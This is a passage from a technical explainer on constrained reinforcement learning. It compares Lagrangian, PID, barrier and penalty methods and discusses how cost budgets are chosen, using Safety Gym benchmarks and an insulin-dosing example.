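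Hazards are scattered over the floor, often between the robot and the goal. Touching one adds to the cost but does not necessarily slow the robot down, so an agent trained only on reward drives straight through them. The layout changes at random in every episode, so agents cannot memorise a safe route. The usual budget is 25 per episode. With a cost of 1 per step in contact, that allows contact in 2.5% of steps. Many later papers have kept this budget. It is a convenient level at which reward and cost conflict, and is not based on any outside safety rule.

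Ray and colleagues recommended judging an algorithm on the return of the final policy, the cost of the final policy, and the average cost over all of training. This average includes every collision that happened while the agent was learning, which matters if it learns on a real robot.

They compared PPO and its older relative TRPO, with and without multipliers, against *constrained policy optimisation*, or CPO, which Achiam had developed with other colleagues in 2017. CPO treats every policy update as a small constrained problem:

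> maximise the estimated reward advantage of the new policy
>
> subject to: estimated cost ≤ d, and the new policy stays close to the old one

The closeness requirement defines a *trust region*, within which estimates from the latest episodes should still be accurate. CPO recalculates the weight on cost at every update, so past excesses don't accumulate in it. In the two-action example, it would move towards going fast one step in ten and stop there. In theory, every policy along the way nearly satisfies the constraint. CPO requires more computation, including an approximation of how sensitive the policy is to each of its parameters and a search for a step size that passes both tests.

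Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO performed poorly on Safety Gym compared with the Lagrangian methods. Achiam worked on both this paper and the one that introduced CPO, so the finding didn't come from a rival group. CPO probably did worse because it depends on accurate cost estimates. If the estimates are consistently too low, CPO overshoots the cost limit by the same amount at every update, whereas a Lagrange multiplier keeps rising until the measured cost comes down.

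The difference looks smaller in later comparisons. *Saute RL* (2022) reports average costs during training of 16.75 for CPO and 16.65 for TRPO with a multiplier, with identical returns, on a task where a car-like robot drives to goals.

### Damping the swings

Stooke and colleagues saw costs overshoot or oscillate in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried with an ordinary multiplier. The cause shows up in the two-action example if the policy changes gradually. Let p be the probability of going fast. The Lagrangian increases with p at the rate 0.6 − λ, so gradient updates behave approximately like

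> dp/dt = a (0.6 − λ)
>
> dλ/dt = b (p − 0.1)

where a and b are the two learning speeds. Together they give

> d²p/dt² = −ab (p − 0.1)

which is the equation for a weight on a frictionless spring. Once p starts to swing around 0.1, it keeps swinging. λ reaches its peak at the moment when p falls back to the budget, a quarter of a cycle too late, and so it pushes p well below 0.1 before it lets go. Most real tasks have some natural friction, because return and cost curve as the policy changes, but it may be weak.

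Control engineers would recognise the dual update as *integral control*, a correction proportional to the sum of past errors. They normally add two more terms, and Stooke and colleagues did the same for λ:

> λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess, J_C − d. I is the running sum of excesses, which cannot go below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary multiplier. *PID* stands for proportional, integral and derivative.

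The proportional term acts as friction in the spring equation, where it contributes −aK_P × dp/dt, a force against the direction of motion. Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 30 between two updates. The ordinary multiplier still rises because the cost is over budget. With K_P = 0.1, the proportional term drops from 2 to 0.5, which eases the pressure on the policy before it overcorrects. The derivative term responds to rising costs even when they are within budget, so it can slow the approach to the limit. The integral term is still needed because without it a small, steady excess would never go away.

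On tasks with Doggo, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation. A large K_I alone could do the same, but it made λ jump between extremes from one update to the next, and the agents got lower returns. With the proportional term, the agents kept returns high and violations low over a wide range of K_I.

Even with PID, a policy that could jump straight to its best response, as in the table, would still alternate between fast and slow, because no single best response spends exactly the budget. The PID constants also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the correct λ ten times larger, although the best policy is the same. Stooke and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. Training then looked nearly identical even when reward scales differed by a factor of a hundred.

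Other researchers have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID and TRPO with a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On the same car task, PID lowered the average cost from 16.65 to 13.72, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83, up from 64.

### Barriers and augmented Lagrangians

A multiplier that starts at zero has no effect until the first breach. Barrier methods instead add a penalty that grows as the policy uses up its budget. An earlier algorithm called IPO uses the basic form of this penalty, the logarithmic term −(1/τ) log(d − J_C), where τ is a constant. The term becomes infinite when the policy reaches its budget, so the policy has to start within budget.

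Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replaced the last stretch of the curve with a straight line. The slope of the penalty acts as a price on cost:

> price = 1 / (τ × unused budget), up to a maximum of τ

With τ = 10, the penalty per unit of cost is 0.02 when 5 units of budget remain and 1 when 0.1 remains. It reaches 10 when 0.01 remains and stays there even when the policy is over budget, so training can start from a policy that breaches the limit. But if breaching the limit raises return by more than 10 per unit of cost, this penalty will not prevent it, whereas an ordinary multiplier would keep rising. The method also falls slightly short of the best return, by at most m/τ for m constraints, plus a term for an exploration bonus it adds near the boundary.

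A Lagrangian method applies no penalty before the policy first breaches its budget, but afterwards it can penalize the policy even while it is within budget, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue. In the two-action example, λ stayed between 0.60 and 1.00 throughout each run of nine compliant updates. The method's real weakness is that λ depends on past costs rather than on how much of the budget is left.

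They tested seven algorithms on four simulated walking robots with speed limits, setting each budget at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. On HalfCheetah, where the budget was 450, TRPO with a multiplier had an average cost of 515 ± 294, and their method averaged 432 ± 16. Their method also had the highest return on two of the robots, and IPO had the highest on the other two. But IPO's barrier failed to keep the policy within budget on three of the four.

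*Augmented Lagrangians* keep the multiplier and add a penalty on the square of the excess. When the policy is over budget, the effective weight on cost becomes

> λ + K × (J_C − d)

and when the policy is within budget, the extra part disappears. This is nearly the same as adding a proportional term to λ, and Stooke and colleagues point out that it produces similar damping.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) changes how K is set. The same change in the network's parameters can alter the cost a lot in some places and hardly at all in others, so *CSPO* divides the extra weight by the squared length of the cost gradient. This makes the correction gentler and less likely to overshoot where the cost is sensitive to small changes, and stronger where it is not.

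### Twelve methods at a budget of 25

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and kept the budget of 25. The table gives the return for six of the methods on four of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. In the first two tasks the agent drives to a goal past hazards, and in the last two it runs with a speed limit.

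| Method | Point robot | Car | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with multiplier | 21.8 (22.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 3,134 (24.3) | 607 (22.6) |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 6.4 (25.1) | 6.2 (24.6) | 3,190 (25.3) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| CPO | 22.6 (26.9) | 26.7 (27.4) | 3,056 (19.6) | 1,639 (28.1) |
| IPO (barrier) | 23.4 (27.5) | 27.4 (27.1) | 3,124 (26.6) | 186 (27.1) |
| APPO (augmented) | 23.1 (24.3) | 26.0 (25.0) | 2,961 (24.5) | 1,230 (23.6) |
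| CSPO | 23.8 (23.7) | 27.1 (24.0) | 3,232 (24.5) | 1,692 (7.1) |

CSPO has the best return within budget on these four tasks, but on another task, HalfCheetah, a method called FOCOPS stayed within budget and earned 2,871 to CSPO's 2,008. CPO looks much better here than it did in 2019. Its returns are close to those of the Lagrangian methods, and its costs are a little over the limit on three of the four tasks. IPO is over the limit on all four.

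PID does well on the running tasks but earns only about a quarter of the usual return on the two driving tasks. This is odd, because driving to goals was one of the tasks on which Stooke and colleagues had shown its advantages. They had tuned the constants by hand and used a network with memory, while Belouadah and colleagues ran the baselines in a shared software library. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. If so, an engineer would learn more from a few careful trials on the task at hand than from a ranking of algorithms.

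The figures are also averages over the last hundred rounds of training. In the two-action example, a plain average would show a cost of 0.1, exactly on budget, even if some rounds went over. Belouadah and colleagues therefore also recorded how often costs went over budget and how many rounds a policy then took to recover. For CSPO on three of the running tasks, recovery took between two and eight rounds on average, and took longer where cost was most sensitive to changes in the network. An engineer could use the same record to choose which version of the policy to keep, though a version's low cost in one batch may be partly luck.

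### Groups instead of value networks

PPO-Lagrangian needs networks to predict future reward and cost, and these take a lot of compute for very large models. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) does not use them. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

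With a cost as well as a reward, the order of operations becomes important. If the program subtracts λ times the cost first and normalises afterwards, whichever quantity varies more takes over. Suppose nearly all attempts succeed, so that rewards in a group vary by only 0.02 while costs vary by 0.3. At λ = 1, cost then counts fifteen times as much as reward. *Constrained GRPO* normalises the two separately and combines them afterwards:

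> advantage = normalised reward − λ × normalised cost

At λ = 1 they now have equal weight in every group.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, to train a robot arm to follow written instructions using camera images. The arm practises inside a *world model*, a network that predicts video of what happens next, so collisions in training do no damage. Another network estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its sixteen highest contact probabilities, the budget is 0.2, and the step size for λ is 0.05. If a group of sixteen attempts has an average cost of 0.5, λ rises by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.015. At that rate, λ would take about 67 groups to rise from 0 to 1.

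A budget of 0.2 limits the average cost per attempt, which depends on how long contact lasts, so it isn't quite a 20% limit on the chance of a collision. If the contact estimates were perfect, a collision lasting sixteen steps or more would have a cost of 1, and one attempt in five could contain one. A touch lasting three steps would have a cost of 3/16, or about 0.19, so every attempt could include one and the policy would still be within budget.

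Separate normalisation also means that λ no longer equals the return gained from an extra unit of budget, because it now weights costs measured in standard deviations, which differ from group to group. If all sixteen attempts in a group collide equally badly, each has a normalised cost of zero, and the group provides no training signal against collisions, however high λ is.

*SafeDojo* reports that, on a simulated benchmark with obstacles close to the target object, its robot arm succeeded without any collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the strongest of six alternatives. When the obstacles were placed along the arm's path instead, a layout it had not trained on, it was only competitive with the best alternative that had no world model. The arm also had the best average results on five real-world tasks. The systems compared also differ in their training data and in how they predict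 collisions, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from the multiplier.

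## Constraints compared with reward penalties

Lagrangian methods train the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost. A designer could instead choose a fixed weight for the cost at the start and subtract the weighted cost from the reward. This can work as well as a constraint for mild preferences and for limits the agent must never breach. But when a rule allows a certain amount of cost, as the glucose targets do, there may be no fixed weight that leads to the best policy within the budget.

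### The argument for constraints

A constraint can use a limit that people know before training. For example, a panel of doctors can agree that glucose should be below 70 mg/dL for no more than 4% of the day. A penalty weight instead sets how many minutes in range make up for a minute below 70 mg/dL, and no panel has agreed on that number. Ray and colleagues add that no formula converts a safety specification into the right weight, so a designer can only check a weight by running the training.

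In *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show how hard it can be to find a suitable penalty weight. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one of two classes had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 hit the 70% target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty weight that came closest to the target.

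Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a good weight. So the experiment, like the grid search by Roy and colleagues, is evidence that good weights take a lot of computation to find, not that they don't exist.

This advantage is largest when an outside source sets both the limit and the budget, as the glucose panel did. A torque rating limits a motor's torque but doesn't specify how often the motor may exceed that limit, so someone still has to choose the budget. Even then, a rate of 2.5% is easier to discuss and check than a penalty weight of 3.

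Ray and colleagues also argue that safety usually *saturates*: past some point, lowering the cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. This is false for some limits. A budget can mark the saturation point, whereas a fixed penalty rewards further reductions at the same rate until the cost reaches zero. For example, a penalty scores each of the earlier dosing rules by its time in range minus a weight times its time below 70. One rule leaves glucose below 70 for 6% of the day and in range for 80%, and the other gives 1% and 70%.

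| Weight | Score of the 6% rule | Score of the 1% rule | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 69 | 6% rule, over budget |
| 2 | 68 | 68 | either |
| 3 | 62 | 67 | 1% rule, most of the budget unused |

A designer could try a penalty that starts only above the budget. This works for the total within one episode if the agent can observe the running total, but not for an average over many days or patients, because the reward in one episode cannot depend on what happens in the others.

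The right weight also changes with the task reward. If the designer doubles the reward for time in range, the scores at a weight of 3 become 142 for the 6% rule and 137 for the 1% rule. The agent switches to the 6% rule, although the safety requirement has not changed. A budget of 4% needs no adjustment. Ray and colleagues similarly point out that a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both jobs.

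Ramirez and colleagues are also concerned about accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the safety rule but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see that raising a budget from 4% to 6% relaxes it. A team that trains with a penalty could get much of the same benefit by publishing a budget in advance and testing the finished policy against it.

### Why the optimal multiplier is not enough

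A defender of penalties can reply that the right weight is merely hard to find. If training with a multiplier eventually finds the best λ, then subtracting λ times the cost from the original reward gives an ordinary reward, so the constraint seems equivalent to a reward penalty.

Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls this the "scalarization fallacy" and gives a two-state counterexample. The agent starts in the left state with probability 0.8 and in the right state with probability 0.2. It can stay or move right from the left state, but can only stay once it is in the right state. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts, and the average cost must not exceed 0.

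| Start and action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move right | 1 | 1 |
| Right, stay | 1 | −1 |

(The original has a second reward with a minimum instead of a cost with a budget, so the signs here are reversed.)

If p is the probability of staying when the agent starts on the left, then

> expected reward = 0.8 (1 − p) + 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p
>
> expected cost = 0.8 (1 − p) − 0.2 = 0.6 − 0.8p

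The cost is within budget when p is at least 0.75. The reward falls as p rises, so the best policy stays left with probability 0.75 and gets an average reward of 0.4. Episodes that start on the right contribute an average credit of 0.2. This offsets the cost of moving right in 20% of all episodes, or a quarter of those that start on the left.

Without randomness, the agent has only two policies. Always moving right has an average cost of 0.6, which is over budget. Always staying is within budget but earns 0.2, half as much as the best policy.

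With the merged reward, moving right from the left state scores 1 − λ and staying scores 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the optimal multiplier, both actions score 0 and every policy earns 0.4 on average. This average is the correct value for the constrained problem, but the merged reward doesn't favour p = 0.75 over any other p. The fast/slow example had the same defect.

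This happens because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is infeasible or suboptimal in the constrained problem, at least one of the policies that maximize the merged reward must be wrong. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the policies that maximize the merged reward always include the right ones, but that identifying the right ones can be as hard as solving the original problem.

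When the merged reward has a single optimal policy, a fixed penalty weight is enough. This is probably more common when actions are continuous. For example, an insulin controller can often give a slightly smaller dose instead of choosing at random between two doses.

A penalty weight λ that keeps changing can succeed where every fixed weight fails. Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, and the policy settled on the right probability when λ changed faster than the policy but kept swinging between its extremes when λ changed more slowly. He says that nearly all the papers that update the two at different speeds update λ more slowly. He had not seen a complete proof that updating λ faster works in general.

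### Coin tosses and starting points

In a problem with finitely many states and n budgets, some optimal policy chooses its actions at random in at most n states. With one budget and a thousand states, for example, that policy takes a fixed action in at least 999 of them.

The right odds depend on where episodes start, however. In the two-state example they change like this:

| Share of episodes that start on the left | Best probability of moving right |
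|---|---|
| 50% or less | 1 |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be best for every mix of starting states. With the constraint, an agent on the left always faces the same two options with the same consequences, but its best choice depends on how many other episodes start on the right, because the limit applies to the average cost over all episodes. In a clinic, this would mean taking more risk with one patient because other patients were doing well, which few doctors would defend.

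Many people would also object to randomised decisions. Szepesvári writes that randomisation is often "too hard to sell", because it makes decisions harder to explain and to account for. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make a decision reproducible, but they do not provide a reason for it. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. According to *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022), people in fields such as medical decision-making may prefer a suboptimal deterministic policy to an optimal randomised one.

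The main problem may be that a limit on the average allows dangerous lows at all, rather than that the rule is random. A fixed rule that leaves a few patients with dangerous lows does as much harm as a random one with the same average, and it may harm the same patients every time.

A result in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports this view. When the running total of cost must stay within budget at every moment of every possible episode, randomizing has no advantage, because for any random policy, some deterministic policy gets at least as much reward and its running cost never exceeds what the random policy's could reach. So if a coin toss seems absurd for a particular safety rule, an average is probably the wrong bound for that rule. Hardly anyone would mind a coin toss when the rule only limits how much a robot's feet slide.

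### Forbidding the coin toss

A designer could keep the average and forbid random choices, but this makes the problem much harder to solve. When the policy may choose at random, a computer can search for a feasible policy quickly with linear programming. When it may not, and there are two or more budgets, finding a feasible policy is *NP-hard*, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

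Szepesvári explains a proof by Eugene Feinberg, which starts from a classic puzzle. Given some towns and the one-way roads between them, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? To turn this into a constrained problem, let the agent drive from town to town and earn 1 each time it leaves its home town, with γ = 0.5. A fixed route that returns home every m steps has a total of

> 1 / (1 − 0.5^m)

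The puzzle of finding a route that visits every town once and returns to the start can be written as a problem with cost constraints. The total counts visits to the starting town, with each visit's weight halved for every step taken before it. With five towns, a full tour gives a total of 32/31, and a loop through only four gives 16/15. Two constraints, a minimum and a maximum, can require the total to be exactly 32/31. A policy that always makes the same move from a given town meets both only by making the full tour, so a fast way to find feasible policies of this kind would also be a fast way to solve the puzzle.

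With a single budget, finding a feasible policy is easy, because the agent can minimise the cost. Finding the best feasible deterministic policy is still NP-hard, but McMahan gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes as close to the best as the designer wants. With more than one budget, even finding a good approximation is intractable in general.

Forbidding randomness also makes fixed penalties less useful. Suppose a third dosing rule leaves glucose below 70 for 4% of the day and in range for 74%. Of the three rules, it is the best one that stays within budget without a coin toss, but it would not score highest at any penalty weight. At a weight of 2 it scores 66, while the other two rules score 68. At lower weights the 6% rule scores highest, and at higher weights the 1% rule does.

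Ramirez and colleagues show that this can happen whenever the trade-off between performance and cost is not convex. Randomly mixing policies would make it convex, so a designer who rules out mixing loses the guarantee of a zero duality gap.

In this case, no fixed weight can express what the constraint does. A plain multiplier would also miss the third rule if the agent always adopted the best rule for the current λ. On a similar problem with a continuous choice, Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier's updates before training settled on the right answer.

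### The reward hypothesis

These examples bear on the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. If he is right, constraints are convenient but not necessary. Szepesvári concluded that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on totals. He still advised researchers to concentrate on problems with a single reward, since much of what they learn there carries over.

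In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which goals a single reward can express. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy five axioms, four from expected utility theory and one about time. Budgets on average cost can violate the *independence* axiom, which requires that someone who prefers A to B still prefers the mixture containing A when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions.

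Bowling and colleagues use an abstract example, but the first two dosing rules give the same reversal. With a 4% budget, a doctor must prefer the 1% rule to the 6% rule. Suppose the patient will follow the 1% rule on a random half of days regardless, and the doctor chooses only the rule for the other half. Choosing the 1% rule again gives 1% below range and 70% in range, while choosing the 6% rule gives averages of 3.5% and 75%. Both are within budget, so the doctor should now prefer the 6% rule. No single reward can produce both preferences, because a reward that favours the 1% rule on its own also favours it on half the days.

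Anyone who thinks rationality requires independence will find it strange to want an average budget. The reversal makes sense if the harm comes from total exposure over many days, because what happens on the other days then matters, but not if a single severe low can kill.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank mediocre policies correctly. They therefore define a task as a ranking of all policies. With a constraint, policies that miss the threshold are ranked by how close they come to it, and policies that meet it are ranked by the main reward. They prove that no single reward gives this ranking, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

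The result depends on that definition. Skalse and Abate show that some reward always works if the task is only to obtain one particular deterministic policy. For example, the designer could give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. But the designer would have to know the policy already, so this is little help in finding it.

### When a penalty is the better choice

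Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences. If an engineer wants a robot to use less energy but has no particular figure in mind, a budget would require choosing an arbitrary limit.

Penalties also have good theoretical support when the agent must never breach a limit. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions for any penalty above a finite threshold, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact value.

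*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) examines how large the penalty C must be when an unsafe state is permanent and gives a reward of −C at every step. It compares the best possible result of a mistake with the worst possible result of staying safe. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and a mistake can take up to 24 steps to cause a failure. At best, the mistake earns 1 for 24 steps and then −C forever, a discounted total of about 21.4 − 78.6C. Staying safe earns at least 0, so it is always better if C is above about 0.27.

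A constraint has the smallest advantage over a penalty for the strictest limits, those with a budget of zero. These limits also cause trouble for a Lagrange multiplier. However, the guarantees for penalties apply to the optimal policy, and only if the agent has a safe action to choose. Ray and colleagues warn that a very severe penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything during training.

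Avoiding unstable training is a better reason to prefer fixed penalties than saving computing time. A fixed penalty cannot oscillate, while a Lagrange multiplier can. In two tests by Ramirez and colleagues, using a multiplier lengthened a training run by only about 5% and 2%.

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, used a reward penalty to reduce collisions by robots that navigate without a map. With an indicator cost, a robot has to collide many times to learn where the danger is. The team instead sampled situations close to a dangerous one, measured the share in which the policy would choose the dangerous action, and subtracted that share from the reward. This penalty led to fewer collisions than a constrained method, while returns stayed good.

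However, the new penalty also outperformed an ordinary collision penalty, so most of the gain probably came from the more informative measure of danger rather than from using a penalty instead of a constraint. A designer could in principle set a budget for the same measure. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues preferred a penalty partly because constrained methods usually train a network to predict future costs, which is difficult when the cost changes with the policy.

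## Choosing the size of the budget

The 4% budget for low glucose comes from an expert panel, but most published experiments have no such standard. Researchers copy the budget from earlier papers or derive it from the behaviour of an unconstrained agent, and neither method establishes how much harm is acceptable. The size of the budget still matters a great deal. On one common task, lowering it from 25 to 10 reduces the agent's return by about 70%.

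### Where budgets come from

A designer who has no standard to take a limit from can train an agent on reward alone and set the budget at a fraction of that agent's cost. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, used budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the cost of an agent trained with ordinary PPO. Such a budget will require some change in behaviour, but the size of the budget depends on how badly the unconstrained agent behaves.

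Yang and colleagues took both the limit and the budget from an unconstrained run. Their speed limit for each walking robot is half the top speed that a PPO agent reached after a million training steps, so the "safe" speed would have been higher if PPO had learned to run faster. On HalfCheetah, their budget of 450 lets the robot break this limit in 45% of a 1,000-step episode.

Many other researchers keep the Safety Gym budget of 25. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies it to four running robots, citing an earlier paper's recommendation. But a unit of cost means different things in different tasks, so 25 is unlikely to be the right budget for all of them. *SGPC* (2026) describes a unit of cost as a step inside one of eight hazard regions in PointGoal1, a step above a speed threshold in the running tasks, and contact with a moving obstacle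 or a wrong button in PointButton1.

The same budget can also be mild in one task and severe in another. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), an unconstrained PPO agent's cost was 1.9 times the budget on PointGoal1, 16 times on CarButton1 and 36 times on a running task with the Walker2d robot. To meet the budget, the agent must therefore roughly halve its cost in the first task and cut it by 97% in the last. On CarButton1, none of the eight constrained algorithms kept more than 8% of the unconstrained agent's return, and only two stayed within budget.

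Some researchers set the budget to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) does this for all its comparison methods, because an average cost of zero allows no breaches. In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue that a positive budget is incompatible with a hard limit such as avoiding collisions, and say that finding a good one often takes a lot of tuning. A budget of zero needs no tuning, but it also means the multiplier can never fall.

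### What a tighter budget costs

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how return changes with cost on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them a simple robot moves around a floor with hazards or obstacles, and in the other four a robot runs with a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO agents with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They also trained agents at two budgets per task with three methods: the best fixed multiplier from the first experiment, ordinary gradient updates, and PID updates. With ten random seeds for everything, this came to

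> 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs

of 35 million steps each.

Each fixed multiplier gives one point on a graph of return against cost, with both averaged over the last 5% of training. The points for a task trace its *return-cost frontier*, which shows roughly how much return an agent can get at each level of cost. The slope is the extra return from raising the budget by one unit. A slightly tighter budget therefore loses a lot of return where the frontier is steep, but almost none where it is flat.

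On PointGoal1, the three methods gave these average returns, with costs in brackets:

| Method | Budget 10 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 5.8 (8.5) | 23.8 (25.5) |
| Gradient updates | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.8 (25.5) |
| PID updates | 22.3 (27.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |

With gradient updates, raising the budget from 10 to 25 more than triples the return, adding about one unit of return per unit of cost. Further cost adds much less return. At a budget of 25, the PID agents incurred 5.3 more cost than the gradient agents, but their return was only 1.9 higher. Budgets of 10 and 25 allow contact with hazards in 1% and 2.5% of steps. Both limits sound strict, and a designer would have trouble guessing that the lower one nearly stops the robot from doing its job.

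The PID result at a budget of 10 looks excellent apart from its cost, which is almost three times the budget. The PID agents behaved much the same at both budgets, probably because their multiplier rose too slowly. When the cost is 17.5 over budget, the gradient rule's step size of 0.035 adds about 0.6 to λ in one update, while the PID rule's integral constant of 0.0001 adds less than 0.002. Spoor and colleagues tested only this one PID setting, so we can infer little from the result about PID control with better constants.

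The shape of the frontier varies by task. On PointCircle1, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 20 and only slightly after that. On PointButton1, it climbs at a fairly constant rate. On Hopper, it climbs steeply up to about 25, levels off until about 300 and then climbs again.

The Hopper curve can't be the true frontier, because randomly mixing a policy from the low end of the curve with one from the high end would beat the policies in the flat stretch. PPO probably missed better policies there, although Spoor and colleagues also smoothed the curves. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1, another algorithm, SAC, produced a less favourable frontier than PPO. A measured frontier therefore depends on the algorithm, and a better one might achieve acceptable reward within a strict budget.

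A frontier would still help someone who has to choose a budget. If doctors could see that reducing time below 70 mg/dL from 4% to 3% would shorten a patient's time in range by only a few minutes, they might well ask for 3%. But the curve shows only how much return is given up for more safety. A bend in it marks the point where further return requires a much larger loss of safety, and the harm to the patient may become unacceptable well before or well after that point. Producing the curve also takes 250 runs per task, at about 23 processor-core hours each.

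### Why no update rule wins everywhere

Spoor and colleagues defined the best method as the one with the highest return among those that met the budget on average. Of the 16 combinations of task and budget, gradient updates were best in seven, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, PointGoal1 with a budget of 25, every method exceeded the budget. In the tasks with hazards and obstacles, gradient updates were best in three of the four comparisons at a budget of 10, and PID was best in three of the four at 25.

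They attribute this to the changing slope of the frontiers. An update rule that settles slightly below the budget loses a lot of return where the frontier is steep and almost none where it is flat. The multiplier also has to reach very different values. The best fixed value was 0.07 for Hopper at a budget of 400 and 7.95 for PointButton1 at a budget of 10. All the adaptive runs started at 1 and used the same constants, which are unlikely to suit both cases.

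Some of the results are also very close. On PointGoal1 at a budget of 25, the fixed multiplier would have won if its average cost had been half a unit lower. On PointButton1 at the same budget, gradient updates had a slightly higher return than PID but exceeded the budget, with an average cost of 26.73. PID won with an average cost of 24.85, but the standard deviation across seeds was 8.39, so several of its ten runs probably exceeded it too. Spoor and colleagues ask whether engineers should train with a stricter budget than the one they need. The frontier would show how much return they would lose by doing so.

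On *HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks in which agents work from camera images, PID updates consistently met the budget and most often beat the other methods. The ordinary multiplier stayed close to the budget but often had the lowest reward. These results favor choosing PID, unlike the PointGoal1 results.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every algorithm at two or more budgets per task, with at least one on a steep stretch of the frontier and one on a flatter stretch. For PointGoal1 they suggest 15 and 40. They do not list the usual 25 for any task. Their budgets are good for comparing algorithms, but are no more connected to a real safety requirement than 25 is.

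### Budgets that no policy can meet

A budget can also be impossible to meet. Suppose a patient will spend at least 6% of the day below 70 mg/dL whatever the agent does. That is 17.28 readings against a budget of 11.52, so the cost is always over by at least 5.76. With a step size of 0.01, λ then rises by at least 0.0576 at every update and reaches about 58 after a thousand updates. At that weight, the agent would give up nearly five hours in range (58 readings) to avoid a single low reading. It would probably keep the patient's glucose high all day and still be over budget.

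Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a small simulated world. They required a robot to spend minimum amounts of time in two areas and as much time as possible in a third, and deliberately set minimums that were impossible to meet together. An ordinary constrained method then produced a policy that never monitored the third area, although that was the robot's main task.

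Software often caps the multiplier λ, which makes an impossible budget harder to notice. Spoor and colleagues used a cap of 100 for PID. Once λ reaches its cap, it stays flat in the training log and could look as if it has converged. The engineer has to check whether the cost is still over budget. If it is, the budget may be impossible to meet, or the agent may not have learned how to meet it. Training a second agent to minimise cost alone helps to distinguish these cases. With several budgets, this test can mislead, because the agent may be able to meet each budget separately but not all of them at once.

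For some limits, an agent that can't avoid a breach should do everything possible to reduce cost. A car that can no longer avoid a collision, for example, should at least brake. Ganai and colleagues build this into the objective. In states where some policy can avoid all breaches, their agent maximises reward without breaching. In other states, it minimises the total discounted cost and returns to safe conditions if it can. This suits collisions better than glucose control, since a patient who can't avoid all lows still needs a reasonable amount of time in range.

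### Relaxing a budget that costs too much

Ding and colleagues' own solution is to let training change the budget. They adapted it from Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, who developed it for tasks such as image classification. The designer supplies a starting budget d and a *relaxation cost* h(u), which is the price of adding u to the budget. Training then looks for the policy and the relaxation together:

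> maximise J_R(π) − h(u)
>
> subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + u, with u ≥ 0

The budget grows until the next bit of relaxation would cost more than the return it buys. Since λ is the return that one more unit of budget buys, the relaxation stops where the slope of h equals λ. A common choice is h(u) = (β/2)u², where β is a constant that the designer picks. The slope is then βu, which gives

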